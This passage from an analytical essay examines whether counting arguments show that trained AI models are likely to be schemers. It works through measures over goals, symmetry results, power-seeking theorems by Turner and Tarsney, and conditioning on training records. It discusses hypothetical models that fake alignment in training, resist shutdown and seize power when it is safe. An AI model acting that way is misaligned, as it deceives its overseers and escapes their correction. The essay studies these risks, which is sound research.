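These answers don't depend on how we describe the case, and the reason for them isn't specific to marbles or cars. But the restriction can settle a choice between two descriptions only if one is more basic. Smithson finds it unclear how to apply the restriction to the cube factory. It also doesn't help with the goals that look h days ahead, because h and 1/h are two ways of writing the same fact, so neither is more basic.

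Smithson's main objection concerns rival hypotheses at the same level. Suppose a process has produced outcome A 98 times in a row. If it has a constant chance of producing A, and every value of that chance was equally probable at the start, the probability that the next outcome is A is 99 per cent. Smithson adds the hypothesis that the chance was constant until now and is zero from now on, which fits the record equally well. Both hypotheses are about the laws that govern the process, so neither is more basic. If they start with equal probabilities, the probability of another A is just under 50 per cent.

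If A stands for good behaviour, the added hypothesis looks a lot like the hypothesis that a model is a schemer. Huemer's restriction doesn't exclude the added hypothesis or determine its weight.

Smithson also considers spreading probability uniformly over all possible laws for such a process. Deterministic laws, under which the chance of A is always 0 or 1, would get a probability of zero simply because so many more laws allow chances in between. He writes that "surely this is no way to settle a dispute over the nature of laws". The strict counting argument for scheming has much the same form.

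### Whether an AI's goals are basic

Belrose and Pope see Huemer's restriction as the most plausible way to rescue the counting argument. If a model's goals are more basic than its behaviour, we could spread weight evenly over goals without spreading it evenly over behaviours. They call this view *goal realism*. It fits a picture that Carlsmith finds in some discussions of scheming, in which a model has a "goal slot" separate from a "goal-achieving engine", and changing what is in the slot redirects the engine.

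Their own view, *goal reductionism*, is that a model learns many habits that different contexts activate, and that attributing a goal to it is a way of summarising the resulting behaviour. They cite Daniel Dennett, Paul and Patricia Churchland and Alex Rosenberg as philosophers with similar views about minds.

They argue partly that a goal slot would be inefficient. They quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully general engine has to keep information irrelevant to its present goal in case it is useful for another, and give up shortcuts that work only for the present one. Training would therefore tend to mix the goal with the skills for achieving it. This is a reason to doubt that the two are completely separate, but they might still be partly separate.

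They also argue that an explicit inner objective need not describe what a system does. They imagine a hospital planner that gets N surgical plans from a language model, scores each with a classifier trained to predict malpractice suits, and picks the plan with the lowest score. With a very large N, they expect plans that exploit quirks of the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate, but not plans that involve blackmailing the administrator or hacking the server. If they are right, strong optimisation for a simple inner objective need not produce scheming. But the designers did not intend a hospital that never operates, so the example lowers the weight of S without raising that of A.

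Another of their arguments responds to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since both catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope follow Rosenberg in replying that there is no precise inner aim for selection to favour. On their view, evolution selects only for suitable behaviour in the situations frogs are likely to meet, and SGD does the same for models.

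That reply works well when two supposed goals never lead to different behaviour. But a schemer and a training saint behave differently once the schemer has a safe chance to take power. Belrose and Pope themselves hold that a goal cannot change without a change of behaviour in some possible scenario. A reductionist can therefore define a schemer by what it would do in such scenarios, put a measure on these patterns of behaviour instead of on goals, and still compare schemers with aligned models.

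Huemer's discussion of laws of nature contains a close parallel. His restriction is to spread probability evenly over whatever is more basic. If laws govern events, the laws are more basic, so we spread probability over the possible chances, and after 98 cases of A another A is 99 per cent likely. If laws only summarise events, the events are more basic, so we spread probability over sequences of events, and another A is 50 per cent likely however many we have seen. By the same reasoning, someone who accepts this restriction and thinks that goals only summarise behaviour would have to say that 98 good actions are no evidence about the 99th, which is false by any ordinary standard. Belrose and Pope avoid this conclusion because they reject indifference altogether and discuss goal realism only as a fallback.

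Goal realism does not justify equal probabilities for goals either. In Huemer's example of an artificial brain, 100,000 of its 4 million possible physical states are painful. He puts the probability of pain at 2.5 per cent, rather than a third for each of pain, pleasure and neither, because the brain feels what it does because of its physical state. If a network has a goal, it presumably has it because of its weights, so by the same rule we should spread probability over settings of the weights. Training produces those settings, so the rule leads further back to the conditions in which training started. Climenhaga distinguishes basic probabilities from the non-basic ones whose values they determine, and the probability of a goal is non-basic on both views.

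### Poincaré's roulette wheel

Sometimes a conclusion holds across a large family of measures for a good reason. Poincaré (1912), in *Calcul des probabilités*, considers a wheel with many equal sectors, alternately red and black. Someone spins it fast, and a fixed pointer marks a sector when the wheel stops. We don't know the distribution of the spin's speed, so we don't know the distribution of the total angle θ the wheel turns through. Poincaré shows that the probability of red is still close to one half.

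Let f(θ) be the unknown probability density of the angle θ, where θ cannot exceed A. Poincaré assumes only that f is continuous and that its slope is never steeper than some number M. Let ε be the angle of one sector.

- Over two neighbouring sectors, f can change by at most 2Mε, since together they are 2ε wide.
- The probability of stopping in one of them therefore differs from that of stopping in the other by at most 2Mε × ε, or 2Mε².
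- The range from 0 to A contains A/ε sectors, which make A/2ε such pairs. Adding up the differences, the probabilities of red and black differ by at most MAε.

As the sectors get narrower, ε shrinks and the difference approaches zero, whatever the shape of f.

Suppose a wheel has 36 sectors and makes up to 20 turns, with a probability density that rises steadily to a peak at 10 turns and then falls steadily to zero. Measured in turns, the range A is 20, the sector width ε is 1/36 and the maximum slope M is 1/100, so the probabilities of red and black differ by at most 0.0056. Red therefore has a probability between 49.7 and 50.3 per cent. If all the spins were within a range of a little over six turns, the slope could be ten times as steep, and red would still be between 47.2 and 52.8 per cent. The argument fails if the croupier can stop the wheel at a chosen sector, because M is then very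 large.

Poincaré's restriction passes all four tests. It limits the slope of the density, and can be stated without reference to red or black. It has independent support, since people can't control a fast spin precisely enough to favour one narrow sector over the next. If we switch between describing a spin by its speed and by the square of its speed, a smooth density stays smooth over any range of fast spins. The limit M changes, but the difference between the probabilities of red and black still vanishes as the sectors get narrower. And the restriction doesn't force the answer to be one half. If every red sector were twice as wide as every black one, the same reasoning would correctly give red a probability of about two thirds.

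Poincaré acknowledges that this result depends on knowing something about the density: "it is because we know something that we can undertake the calculation".

Our knowledge of the wheel matters at least as much as our knowledge of the spins. A slightly faster spin moves the pointer to the next sector, so red and black alternate many times over the range of likely speeds. Every small range of speeds contains about equal amounts of both, so an uneven density over speeds is unlikely to favour either colour by much. In *Probability Out Of Determinism*, Strevens bases an account of physical probability on this reasoning, known as the *method of arbitrary functions*.

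de Canson (2022), in *Objectivity and the Method of Arbitrary Functions*, disputes the special role of the dynamics. The mathematics requires only that a finely divided set of possibilities be sorted into a few coarse outcomes in the right proportions, and it would work equally well if no physical process did the sorting. That is correct about the theorem. But we also need a reason to believe that the possibilities are arranged in this way, and for a roulette wheel the dynamics provide it. de Canson also argues that a robust probability is not for that reason an objective one. Outcomes in chaotic systems depend very sensitively on how they start, but their probabilities are no less objective.

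### What would play the part of the wheel

For goals, the starting point of a training run would correspond to the spin, and the training process that turns it into a model would correspond to the wheel. The starting point includes the network's random initial weights and the order of its training examples. We could then set a goal's measure equal to the total measure of the starting points that lead to it.

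**Result 3.** *Divide finitely many starting points into groups of similar ones. Suppose that in every group at least a share σ of the starting points leads to schemers and at most a share α leads to aligned models. Suppose also that every starting point has positive weight, and that none has more than B times the weight of another in the same group. If σ > B·α, schemers robustly dominate aligned goals.*

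In a group of n starting points, at least σn lead to schemers and at most αn lead to aligned models. Since σn > B·αn, schemers outweigh aligned models in every group by Result 2, and therefore in total.

This improves on Result 2 because B now limits only the differences in weight between similar starting points. If 30 per cent of every group leads to schemers and 10 per cent to aligned models, schemers dominate for any B below 3, even if one group has a million times the weight of another. This bound is also easier to defend than a bound on goals, for the same reason that we expect similar spins to be about equally likely. The result also holds with schemers and aligned models swapped, so it doesn't favour either in advance.

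The demanding assumption is that schemers have the larger share in *every* group. Whole regions of starting points might instead lead to only one kind of model. Whether schemers outnumber aligned models would then depend on how much weight the measure gives each region.

With the roulette wheel, we know how spins lead to colours but not how the spins are distributed. With neural networks, developers choose the distribution of initial weights, but nobody knows which weights lead to which goals. Until someone measures this relationship or derives it from a theory of training, σ and α are unknown.

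Developers choose the data and the rewards, and they change them when they don't like the results, so a smooth distribution over training methods would misrepresent what they do. If they could recognise aligned models, they could aim for them and overturn a result that held for every smooth distribution. But a schemer behaves well in training too, so developers who judge only by behaviour there can influence which model they get but can't tell whether it is aligned.

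## Requiring symmetry between goals

A symmetry requirement makes the weights of certain goals exactly equal, while a weight bound only limits how unequal they can be. Someone who knows nothing about what an AI wants has no obvious reason to think it more likely to value paperclips at 10 and staples at 5 than the other way round, so they might admit only measures that give those two goals the same weight. If swaps like this turn aligned goals into scheming ones, schemers can outweigh aligned goals under every measure that gives swapped goals equal weight.

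### Mapping aligned goals to scheming goals

We derive the next result from the definitions rather than taking it from the literature on scheming, although several theorems about power use the same idea. Let T be a one-to-one map from goals to goals. T leaves a measure unchanged if every set of goals has the same measure as its image under T.

**Result 4.** *Suppose that each measure μ in M has a map that leaves it unchanged and sends every aligned goal to a scheming goal. Suppose also that μ gives positive weight to the leftover scheming goals, which are not images of aligned goals. Then schemers robustly dominate aligned goals. If each μ has n such maps, and no two of them send aligned goals to the same scheming goal, schemers weigh at least n times as much as aligned goals.*

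Let T(A) be the set of images of the aligned goals under T. T leaves μ unchanged, so T(A) has the same weight as A. T(A) lies inside S, and the rest of S has positive weight, so μ(S) > μ(A). With n maps, S contains n disjoint sets that each have the same weight as A. The proof requires the total weight to be finite, as it is for probabilities.

For example, suppose a goal gives the values 10, 5 and 0, in some order, to three outcomes: the designers stay in charge, the world fills with paperclips, or the world fills with staples. There are six such goals. The two that rank the designers staying in charge highest are aligned. Suppose for now that scheming always works. Then the other four goals lead to scheming.

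| Value of designers in charge, paperclips, staples | Kind of goal | Weights that respect one swap | Weights that respect every swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | Aligned | 24% | 1/6 |
| 10, 0, 5 | Aligned | 24% | 1/6 |
| 5, 10, 0 | Scheming | 24% | 1/6 |
| 0, 10, 5 | Scheming | 24% | 1/6 |
| 5, 0, 10 | Scheming | 2% | 1/6 |
| 0, 5, 10 | Scheming | 2% | 1/6 |

The 24 and 2 per cent weights stay the same when we swap the values of the designers and the paperclips. Schemers lead by 52 to 48 on this measure, entirely because of the two goals that put staples first. If the weights must also stay the same when we swap the values of the designers and the staples, all six goals have equal weight and schemers lead by two to one. Measures can still give different weights to different sets of values. A measure could give goals with the values 10, 9 and 0 a thousand times the weight of goals with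 the values 10, 5 and 0, and schemers would still lead by two to one.

Approximate symmetry is enough. If each of the n maps shrinks the weight of a set by at most a factor of B, schemers weigh at least n/B times as much as aligned goals. Schemers therefore outweigh aligned goals whenever n is greater than B, provided they have some weight. With a thousand such maps, they can do so even if a process favours each aligned goal over each of its images by a factor of up to several hundred.

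Symmetry alone does not favour schemers, however.

**Result 5.** *If a map leaves μ unchanged and exchanges S and A completely, then μ(S) = μ(A).*

If S is the set of images of A, it has the same measure as A. The advantage of scheming goals in Result 4 therefore comes from scheming goals that are not images of aligned goals, or from having several maps whose images do not overlap.

With infinitely many goals, we can often make either side outweigh the other by choosing the map. Take the two lists from the beginning, in which the scheming goals concern paperclips up to some year and the aligned goals differ in how many seconds they prefer a task to take. One map exchanges the nth aligned goal with the (2n)th scheming goal, leaving over the odd-numbered scheming goals. Another exchanges the nth scheming goal with the (2n)th aligned goal, leaving over the odd-numbered aligned goals. No finite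 measure can be symmetric under both maps and give positive weight to the leftovers, because each side would then outweigh the other. A defender of the counting argument therefore needs a reason to require one symmetry and reject the other.

### Orbits and "most" reward functions

The best-known theorems that use such swaps are about power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A reward function gives each state a number, and the agent follows the best policy for that function, discounting later rewards at some rate.

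In their main example, the agent starts at a junction. It can go left, go right, or enter a state that it can never leave, which might represent shutdown. If it goes right, it can reach two states and settle in either. The left side also has two states, but the agent can settle in only one.

They define the power of a state, roughly, as the reward per step that the agent could get from there on, averaged over a range of reward functions. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state on the right has a power of 2/3 when the agent does not discount the future, because the agent can stay in the better of two states, and the larger of two such numbers averages 2/3. Seeking more power is not always optimal. In another small environment, one direction leads to a power of 3/4 and another to a power of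 2/3, but the direction with more power is optimal for only a third of these reward functions.

The *orbit* of a reward function contains every reward function we can make from it by swapping rewards between states. The orbit of a probability distribution over reward functions contains every distribution we can make from it in the same way. A distribution favours one of two choices if that choice is more likely to be optimal under it. Suppose the options that follow one choice include a relabelled copy of the options that follow another, and the agent cannot reach the states involved in any other way. Turner and colleagues prove that, for any distribution over reward functions, at least as many members of its orbit favour the choice with more options as favour the other.

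The proof resembles that of Result 4. A swap turns each distribution that favours the side with fewer options into one that favours the side with more, and it never turns two different distributions into the same one. So at least as many distributions in the orbit favour the side with more options as favour the side with fewer. Turner and colleagues also show that agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend not to end up in any one state when they could settle in several others. Since shutdown is usually a single state, avoiding it is optimal for most reward functions.

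*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a simple version based on the video game Pac-Man. A player either dies at once by meeting a ghost, or survives and gets a cherry or an apple. If a utility function makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival optimal. Of the six ways to assign three different values, two favour death and four favour survival. In general, if n swaps each move the choice from one set of outcomes to another and never produce the same utility function twice, at least n times as many members of every orbit favour the second set as the first.

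Turner and Tadepalli show that the counts also hold for agents that aren't optimal, including those that accept any outcome above some threshold and those that usually, but not always, choose better outcomes. Even an agent that ignores its values and picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two times out of three, so in this example the number of outcomes on each side is enough to produce the result.

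These theorems are about most members of each orbit, which is much weaker than a claim about every measure. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that an agent playing this game likes death best, and gives the cherry 8 per cent and the apple 2 per cent. Swapping the three probabilities among the outcomes produces an orbit of six distributions. Four of them favour survival, as the theorem requires, but this person's own distribution favours death, and the theorem is no reason to change it. In a starker example from Turner and colleagues, someone is certain that the agent at their junction gets reward only in a particular state on the left, so going left is optimal with probability 1.

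So if M contains a whole orbit, a majority within the orbit is not enough for robust dominance. We could conclude from the majority that the agent will probably keep its options open only if we treated the orbit's members as equally credible. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "most" assumes a count over each orbit and that some members may be likelier than others in practice. The earlier objection to counting arguments applies here too.

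"Most" becomes "every" when a distribution stays the same under all swaps. Its orbit then has only one member, so whatever holds for most of the orbit holds for the distribution itself. Turner and colleagues note that this covers every case in which the states' rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution. Their theorems therefore give a robust result for the family of permutation-invariant measures. But they also point out that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and this prior information about real systems is a reason to reject permutation invariance.

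### Tarsney's family of measures

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, starts with a family of measures and looks for results that hold under all of them. An agent faces a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of at least three outcomes. Its goal is a utility function that gives each outcome a value between 0 and 1, and it maximises expected utility. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

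- It is *symmetric*: swapping values between outcomes does not change how likely a utility function is.
- It is *regular*: every region of possible utility functions that has some volume has a positive probability.
- It is *almost surely non-uniform*: the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Tarsney presents the conditions as a way to express ignorance about an agent's goals. He includes the third because a system that is indifferent between all outcomes has, in effect, no goals. He doesn't assume that the values of different outcomes are independent, or that every value is equally likely, because ignorance does not clearly support either assumption.

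In this framework, a position matters only for the *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) it makes available. Tarsney considers four ways position X could give an agent more power than position Y. For each, he proves how likely an agent with a randomly generated utility function is to choose X, assuming it chooses at random between equally good options.

| Relation between the lotteries available at Y and at X | Probability of choosing X under every measure in the family |
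|---|---|
| X has all of Y's lotteries and more | Above 1/2 |
| Y's lotteries all lie inside X's, with room to spare in every direction | 1 |
| X has a relabelled copy of Y's lotteries and more | At least 1/2 |
| A relabelled copy of Y's lotteries lies inside X's, with room to spare in every direction | Above 1/2 |

These results have the form of robust dominance because they hold for every distribution that meets the conditions. They are also a stronger kind of result than one that holds for a majority of each orbit.

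Tarsney's example of the relation that guarantees only "at least 1/2" shows why Result 4 needs the leftover goals to have positive weight. Going up leads to outcome 1 with probability 1/2, outcome 2 with 1/3 and outcome 3 with 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 in the up option gives the first down option, so going down offers a matching option and one more. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up, and an agent with the opposite preference goes down. Swapping the outcomes turns each group into the other, so the two groups have equal weight. The extra option attracts only agents that would have gone down anyway.

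Tarsney also proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One position lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two with probability 1/2 each. Another lets it raise any one outcome to probability 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and one at 0 expects 1 from ruling out the bad outcome, but only 4/5 from raising a good one. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and two at 0 expects 1/2 from ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 from raising the good one. A distribution that meets all three of Tarsney's conditions for ignorance about goals can concentrate almost entirely on either sort of agent, so those conditions leave many choices unpredictable.

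He thinks the results are more informative about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would prefer that position unless they already expected to do very well or seeking power had very serious downsides. If future AI systems share a world with many others and none has a realistic chance of such power, he expects that we can infer relatively little about their behaviour from instrumental convergence (the tendency of different goals to call for the same means).

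### When the conclusion is scheming

A result about power does not transfer directly to scheming, because aligned goals can also make power useful. Suppose the designers in the Pac-Man example want the agent to get the cherry, and only a preference for the apple leads to scheming. Under every symmetric measure, goals that favour survival outweigh goals that favour death by two to one. But swapping the cherry and the apple turns every aligned goal into a scheming goal and vice versa, so the two groups have equal measure, as in Result 5. For schemers to outnumber aligned goals, we would have to add more outcomes that only a schemer would want.

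The earlier example with paperclips and staples also assumed that scheming always works. Suppose instead that scheming succeeds with probability q. The model gets its favourite outcome if it succeeds and something it values at 0 if it fails. If the model behaves well throughout, the designers stay in charge. A model then schemes only if q times the value of its favourite outcome exceeds the value it places on the designers staying in charge.

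**Result 6.** *In this example, if q is less than 1, schemers do not robustly dominate aligned goals on Tarsney's family of measures.*

One measure that meets all three of Tarsney's conditions spreads 99 per cent of its weight evenly over goals that value all three outcomes between some number above q and 1, and the other 1 per cent evenly over all possible goals. Scheming has an expected value of at most q, and the first group of goals all value the designers staying in charge at more than that, so schemers have at most 1 per cent of the weight. By symmetry, each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be a goal's favourite, so aligned goals have a third of the weight.

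These are agents that are easy to please and have little to gain from a gamble. Schemers lead under other measures in the family. If the three values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, schemers have weight 2q/3 and aligned goals have weight 1/3, so schemers lead when q is above 1/2. But robust dominance would require either certain success or a further restriction on how strongly goals distinguish between outcomes. Ignorance gives us no more reason to adopt such a restriction than to adopt the opposite one. Tarsney thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure is costly, and he notes that this requires a well-motivated distribution over utility functions.

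Schemers also differ from aligned models in the time horizon of their goals, which suggests another map. We could pair "collect gold coins during this episode" with "collect as many gold coins as possible over all time". If the first goal is aligned and the second makes scheming worthwhile, this map has the form that Result 4 requires. However, it applies only to aligned goals about the near term. We would need a different map for aligned goals about the distant future, which designers may want a model to have.

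Training might treat the two goals alike, because by definition it does not actively push a model to look beyond the episode, and a model that already understands its situation can get the same reward with either goal.

The symmetry is much less plausible before the model understands its situation. Carlsmith's test case with daily rewards includes an agent that cares about future days but doesn't know it is in training. If training doesn't push the agent to consider the next day, this agent gives reward to the next day's agent and scores worse than one that takes it. Training would then reduce its concern for the future. By the time the model knows enough to take the reward for strategic reasons, it may already have a short-term goal. Even after the model understands its situation, a schemer has to do extra reasoning to reach the same action, and a simplicity weighting would break the symmetry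 wherever the descriptions of the two goals differ in length.

Lengthening the horizon also produces only one scheming goal for each aligned goal, so the two tie unless other scheming goals have positive weight. To get a large lead from symmetry, we must also change the goal's object, pairing "coins during this episode" with staples over all time, happiness over all time and so on. These pairings are harder to defend. A model learns about coins because they predict its reward, but its training need not involve staples at all. The most plausible symmetry therefore gives schemers little or no lead, and a large lead requires assuming that this obvious difference doesn't affect which goals training produces.

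Turner and Tadepalli's theorem can cover training processes as well as ideal agents, so it might seem to avoid this problem. They call a decision process *retargetable* if permuting its inputs can redirect its choice from one set of outcomes to another. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the difficult Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, whatever the reward function. A better algorithm that explores several rooms will fetch a sword from another room if we swap the rewards for the sword and the key. Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable training methods to be more retargetable, and speculate that different rewards would give an AI different internal goals.

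But they permute the reward function, which the developers choose. The counting argument for scheming compares goals that could result from the *same* reward function. A training process could respond perfectly to every change in the reward and still always produce aligned models, or always produce schemers, from the rewards that developers think are good. Retargetability therefore does not imply any symmetry between aligned models and schemers. A theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar about goals that fit the training record comes closer to the relevant comparison.

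### Dreamland and permuted values

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems do not support the conclusion that AI systems are likely to seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. One of his objections is that avoiding shutdown is not the same as seeking that much power. An agent that resists shutdown might want to help people, save whales or drink green tea. Showing that it would keep its options open does not show that it would accept a catastrophe to do so.

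Thorstad also reports related doubts from the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. Gallow thinks superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering humans could close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. He also distinguishes a bias towards keeping options available from a bias towards maximizing the chance that they remain available. According to Thorstad, Gallow concludes that showing that agents will seek power in any problematic sense requires more substantive assumptions about what they are like and what they want.

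Tarsney replies to another of Gallow's points, that we can define power so that its usefulness is a tautology, for example as the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up. Tarsney grants that two of his results are mathematically simple, but argues that they have consequences. An agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will give something up or take some risk to reach it. The results also cover survival, at least approximately, since an agent that stays alive could usually do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had died. This is a good answer to the charge of triviality, but it does not settle how much risk an agent would accept, and Result 6 shows that the comparison between schemers and aligned goals can depend on that.

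Thorstad's most distinctive objection uses an example he calls Dreamland, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and by the theorem most reward functions then favour entering it. In a simple version with shutdown and two other outcomes, shutdown is the agent's favourite a third of the time under a symmetric measure. If eight dream states replace shutdown, eight of the ten outcomes are harmless, so the agent's favourite is one of them 80 per cent of the time.

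Thorstad sees a dilemma. Either agents would enter Dreamland, in which case we could make them safe by telling them about it, or they would see that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. He sympathises with the second answer but thinks it abandons the kind of counting that made shutdown look unlikely.

A defender can reply that it abandons only careless counting. An agent may value paperclips and staples differently, but hardly any agent cares about the difference between counting 100 sheep and counting 101. We could then require symmetry only between outcomes that differ in some important respect. This reply is reasonable, but it gives up full permutation invariance, because a symmetric measure cannot make the dream states more alike in value than any other outcomes. It also requires an account of which differences are important. Without one, the restriction fails the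 test of redescription, since we can change the result by dividing outcomes more finely. The same question arises for the long list of things that a schemer might want over all time. If a training process treats paperclips over all time and staples over all time as variants of one kind of goal, adding more such variants should add little weight to S.

His other main objection is that permuting an agent's values is poor evidence of how a real agent will behave. Thorstad prefers helping an old lady across the street to robbing her. Swapping the values of these outcomes describes a person who would rather rob her, but that doesn't show he could easily have been that person. If we add blackmail and murder, there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes, and 18 of them put a crime first. Nobody would conclude that a typical person has a 75 per cent chance of preferring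 a crime, or that the chance would rise if we thought of more crimes. A well-motivated restriction has to avoid false results like this. Thorstad adds that such counting is no better a guide to the behaviour of a superintelligent AI with good, though imperfect, training and capacity for moral learning than it is to his own.

Tarsney's approach suggests a partial defence. He uses symmetry to represent ignorance, and we know what people tend to want but know much less about the goals of future AI systems. However, Tarsney explicitly does not claim that their goals will be random or nearly random, and he allows that they might predictably have benign values. On his reading, permutation-invariant measures describe what someone should expect before learning how developers train a system, not necessarily what the training produces.

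The comparison with robbery is also weaker for scheming than for crime in general. A child who robs people is likely to face punishment, so upbringing can distinguish between the child's actual values and the permuted ones. A schemer behaves like an aligned model during training and gets the same reward, so training on behaviour cannot tell the two apart as easily. Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused, for sound moral reasons, when asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to cure cancer faster. That is evidence that the model understands what people want, but a capable schemer would give the same answer. The objection still shows that a symmetry between permuted values needs support from facts about training, and nobody has provided that support for most of the swaps in these theorems.

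Turner now rejects the step from such theorems to predictions about trained networks. He describes his two papers on power as being about irrelevant counting arguments, and argues that even if most functions have some property, SGD won't necessarily find one that does. He thinks a better argument for scheming would require estimating how much of the space of possible network weights leads to it. The proofs, which concern permutations of rewards and utilities, are unaffected, but he doesn't think anyone has shown that training respects those permutations.

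## Keeping only the goals that fit the training record

Permuting values ignores what a model did in training. We could instead require every measure to fit the training record, which consists of the situations the model met and how it behaved in them. A goal is *training-compatible* if that behaviour was the best way to pursue it, given what the model knew. Let C be the set of training-compatible goals. To *condition* a measure on the record, we set the weight of every goal outside C to zero and keep the remaining weights in the same proportions.

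Requiring goals to fit the training record has better independent support than requiring a symmetry, because developers have the record and anyone who accepts ordinary learning from evidence should use it. Its effect on the comparison between schemers and aligned goals depends on which goals it removes.

### What conditioning does to the ratio

**Result 7.** *Suppose that a share s of the weight of S and a share a of the weight of A is training-compatible, and that a is above zero. Conditioning then multiplies the ratio of S to A by s/a.*

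After conditioning on C, schemers have weight s·μ(S)/μ(C) and aligned goals have weight a·μ(A)/μ(C). μ(C) cancels in the ratio of these weights, so the ratio changes only if training removes a larger share of one set than of the other.

Suppose schemers start with 5 per cent of the weight, aligned goals with 1 per cent and all other goals with 94 per cent. The training record fits every scheming and aligned goal, but it rules out most of the others, leaving them with only 1 of their 94 percentage points. After rescaling, schemers have 71 per cent of the weight and aligned goals have 14 per cent, but the ratio between them is still five to one. If their starting weights were swapped, aligned goals would end with 71 per cent.

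A schemer that perfectly imitates an aligned model leaves the same training record, so s and a are equal. Perfect imitation protects schemers from removal, but it does not give them a lead they lacked before.

The training record can favour schemers when the rewards are flawed. Suppose developers want a robot to collect coins without damaging the furniture but reward only the coins, and the trained robot breaks a chair to reach one. Breaking the chair is not optimal for the intended goal, but it may be optimal for a schemer. Carlsmith points out that schemers need not behave in aligned ways during training if the training signal is faulty. If the record rules out every aligned goal, schemers outweigh aligned goals under every measure that gives the surviving schemers any weight. But then the developers could see from the record that the model was not aligned.

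### Why the record seems to favour schemers

In Carlsmith's counting argument, few non-scheming goals lead to high training scores, but a great many long-term goals do if scheming would help achieve them. Keeping only the goals that lead to high scores therefore removes most non-scheming goals and hardly any scheming ones.

Keeping only the goals that fit the training record raises the schemers' share of the total weight, as in the example where it went from 5 to 71 per cent, because few non-scheming goals survive. But aligned goals are among those few, at least when the rewards are sound, so schemers gain no weight relative to them. Any lead over aligned goals has to come from the starting measure, for instance from counting paperclips, staples and happiness over all time as separate goals.

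The reasoning also assumes that the model is situationally aware. Until the model knows that it is in training, a long-term goal can reduce its reward, as in Carlsmith's test case with daily rewards, and the record then counts against that goal. Suppose there are 1,000 scheming goals and 10 aligned ones, all with equal weight, and the early part of the record rules out 995 of the scheming goals and 2 of the aligned ones. Even if the later part rules out nothing, only 5 scheming goals remain against 8 aligned ones. The remaining scheming goals would tend to be close to what training rewards, such as getting gold things over all time.

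A defender can reply that the model's goal may have changed during training. A scheming goal could appear after the model becomes aware, or SGD could turn the model into a schemer because that is the easiest way to improve its score. Only the record since the goal appeared would then count against it. But conditioning is then less simple, because we need to know which goals can appear late in training, and that depends on the network as well as on its behaviour.

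The other presupposition is that scheming is a good strategy for the model's goal. A long-term goal fits the record only if behaving well in training served it better than the alternatives. Carlsmith reports an objection from Katja Grace that a schemer's goal might "float around". A model that is gaming its training behaves the same way whichever long-term goal it has, so nothing holds the goal in place. Drift from one scheming goal to another would not directly change the weight of S, but a model that expected its goal to drift would have less reason to scheme.

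Some motives for scheming would survive such drift. For example, a model might value AI systems having power regardless of what those systems wanted. Carlsmith observes that several of these motives require more specific goals, which weakens the claim that almost any long-term goal would motivate scheming.

### When evidence cannot narrow a family

Conditioning a family means conditioning each measure in it. If a family has weight bound B on a finite list of goals, the conditioned family consists of all measures on the surviving goals that respect the same bound. This is because we can extend any such measure to the full list by giving each removed goal the smallest weight in use. By Result 2, schemers then robustly dominate exactly when the surviving scheming goals outnumber the surviving aligned ones by a factor of more than B. In the earlier example with 12 scheming and 3 aligned goals,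 a record that removed 10 scheming goals and no aligned ones would end robust dominance for every B.

The family of all measures cannot.

**Result 8.** *Suppose M contains every measure that gives training-compatible goals some weight. After conditioning, it contains every measure on the training-compatible goals.*

Any measure on C can be extended by giving weight zero to everything outside C. The extended measure is in M, and conditioning on C does not change it. If C contains at least one scheming goal and one aligned goal, the lower probability of scheming is 0 and the upper probability is 1, just as they were before training.

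Philosophers call this *belief inertia*. Vallinder's *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* explains it with an example from James Joyce. A coin has an unknown bias, and someone with no evidence about it admits every probability density over the possible biases. She then sees 500 heads in 1,000 flips. Each density moves towards a fair coin, but some still give the next flip a 99 per cent chance of heads, and others give it 1 per cent. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) similarly shows that the generalised Bayes rule, a standard way of updating imprecise probabilities, cannot update without prior information, however strong the data.

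Joyce accepts the result for the coin. In his view, someone who really knows nothing about the bias also knows nothing about how the flips should change their opinion. He mentions a possible way to avoid the result but does not endorse it. We could admit only densities that give some weight to every range of biases and put the initial chance of heads between fixed limits, such as 0.1 and 0.9.

Vallinder proves that this isn't enough. The beta distribution with parameters 8,850 and 1,150 meets both conditions and gives heads an initial chance of 8,850/10,000, or 0.885. After 500 heads in 1,000 flips, the chance is 9,350/11,000, or 0.85. For any value between the limits, some distribution that meets both conditions gives heads that chance after the same flips, so the range never gets narrower than it was at the start.

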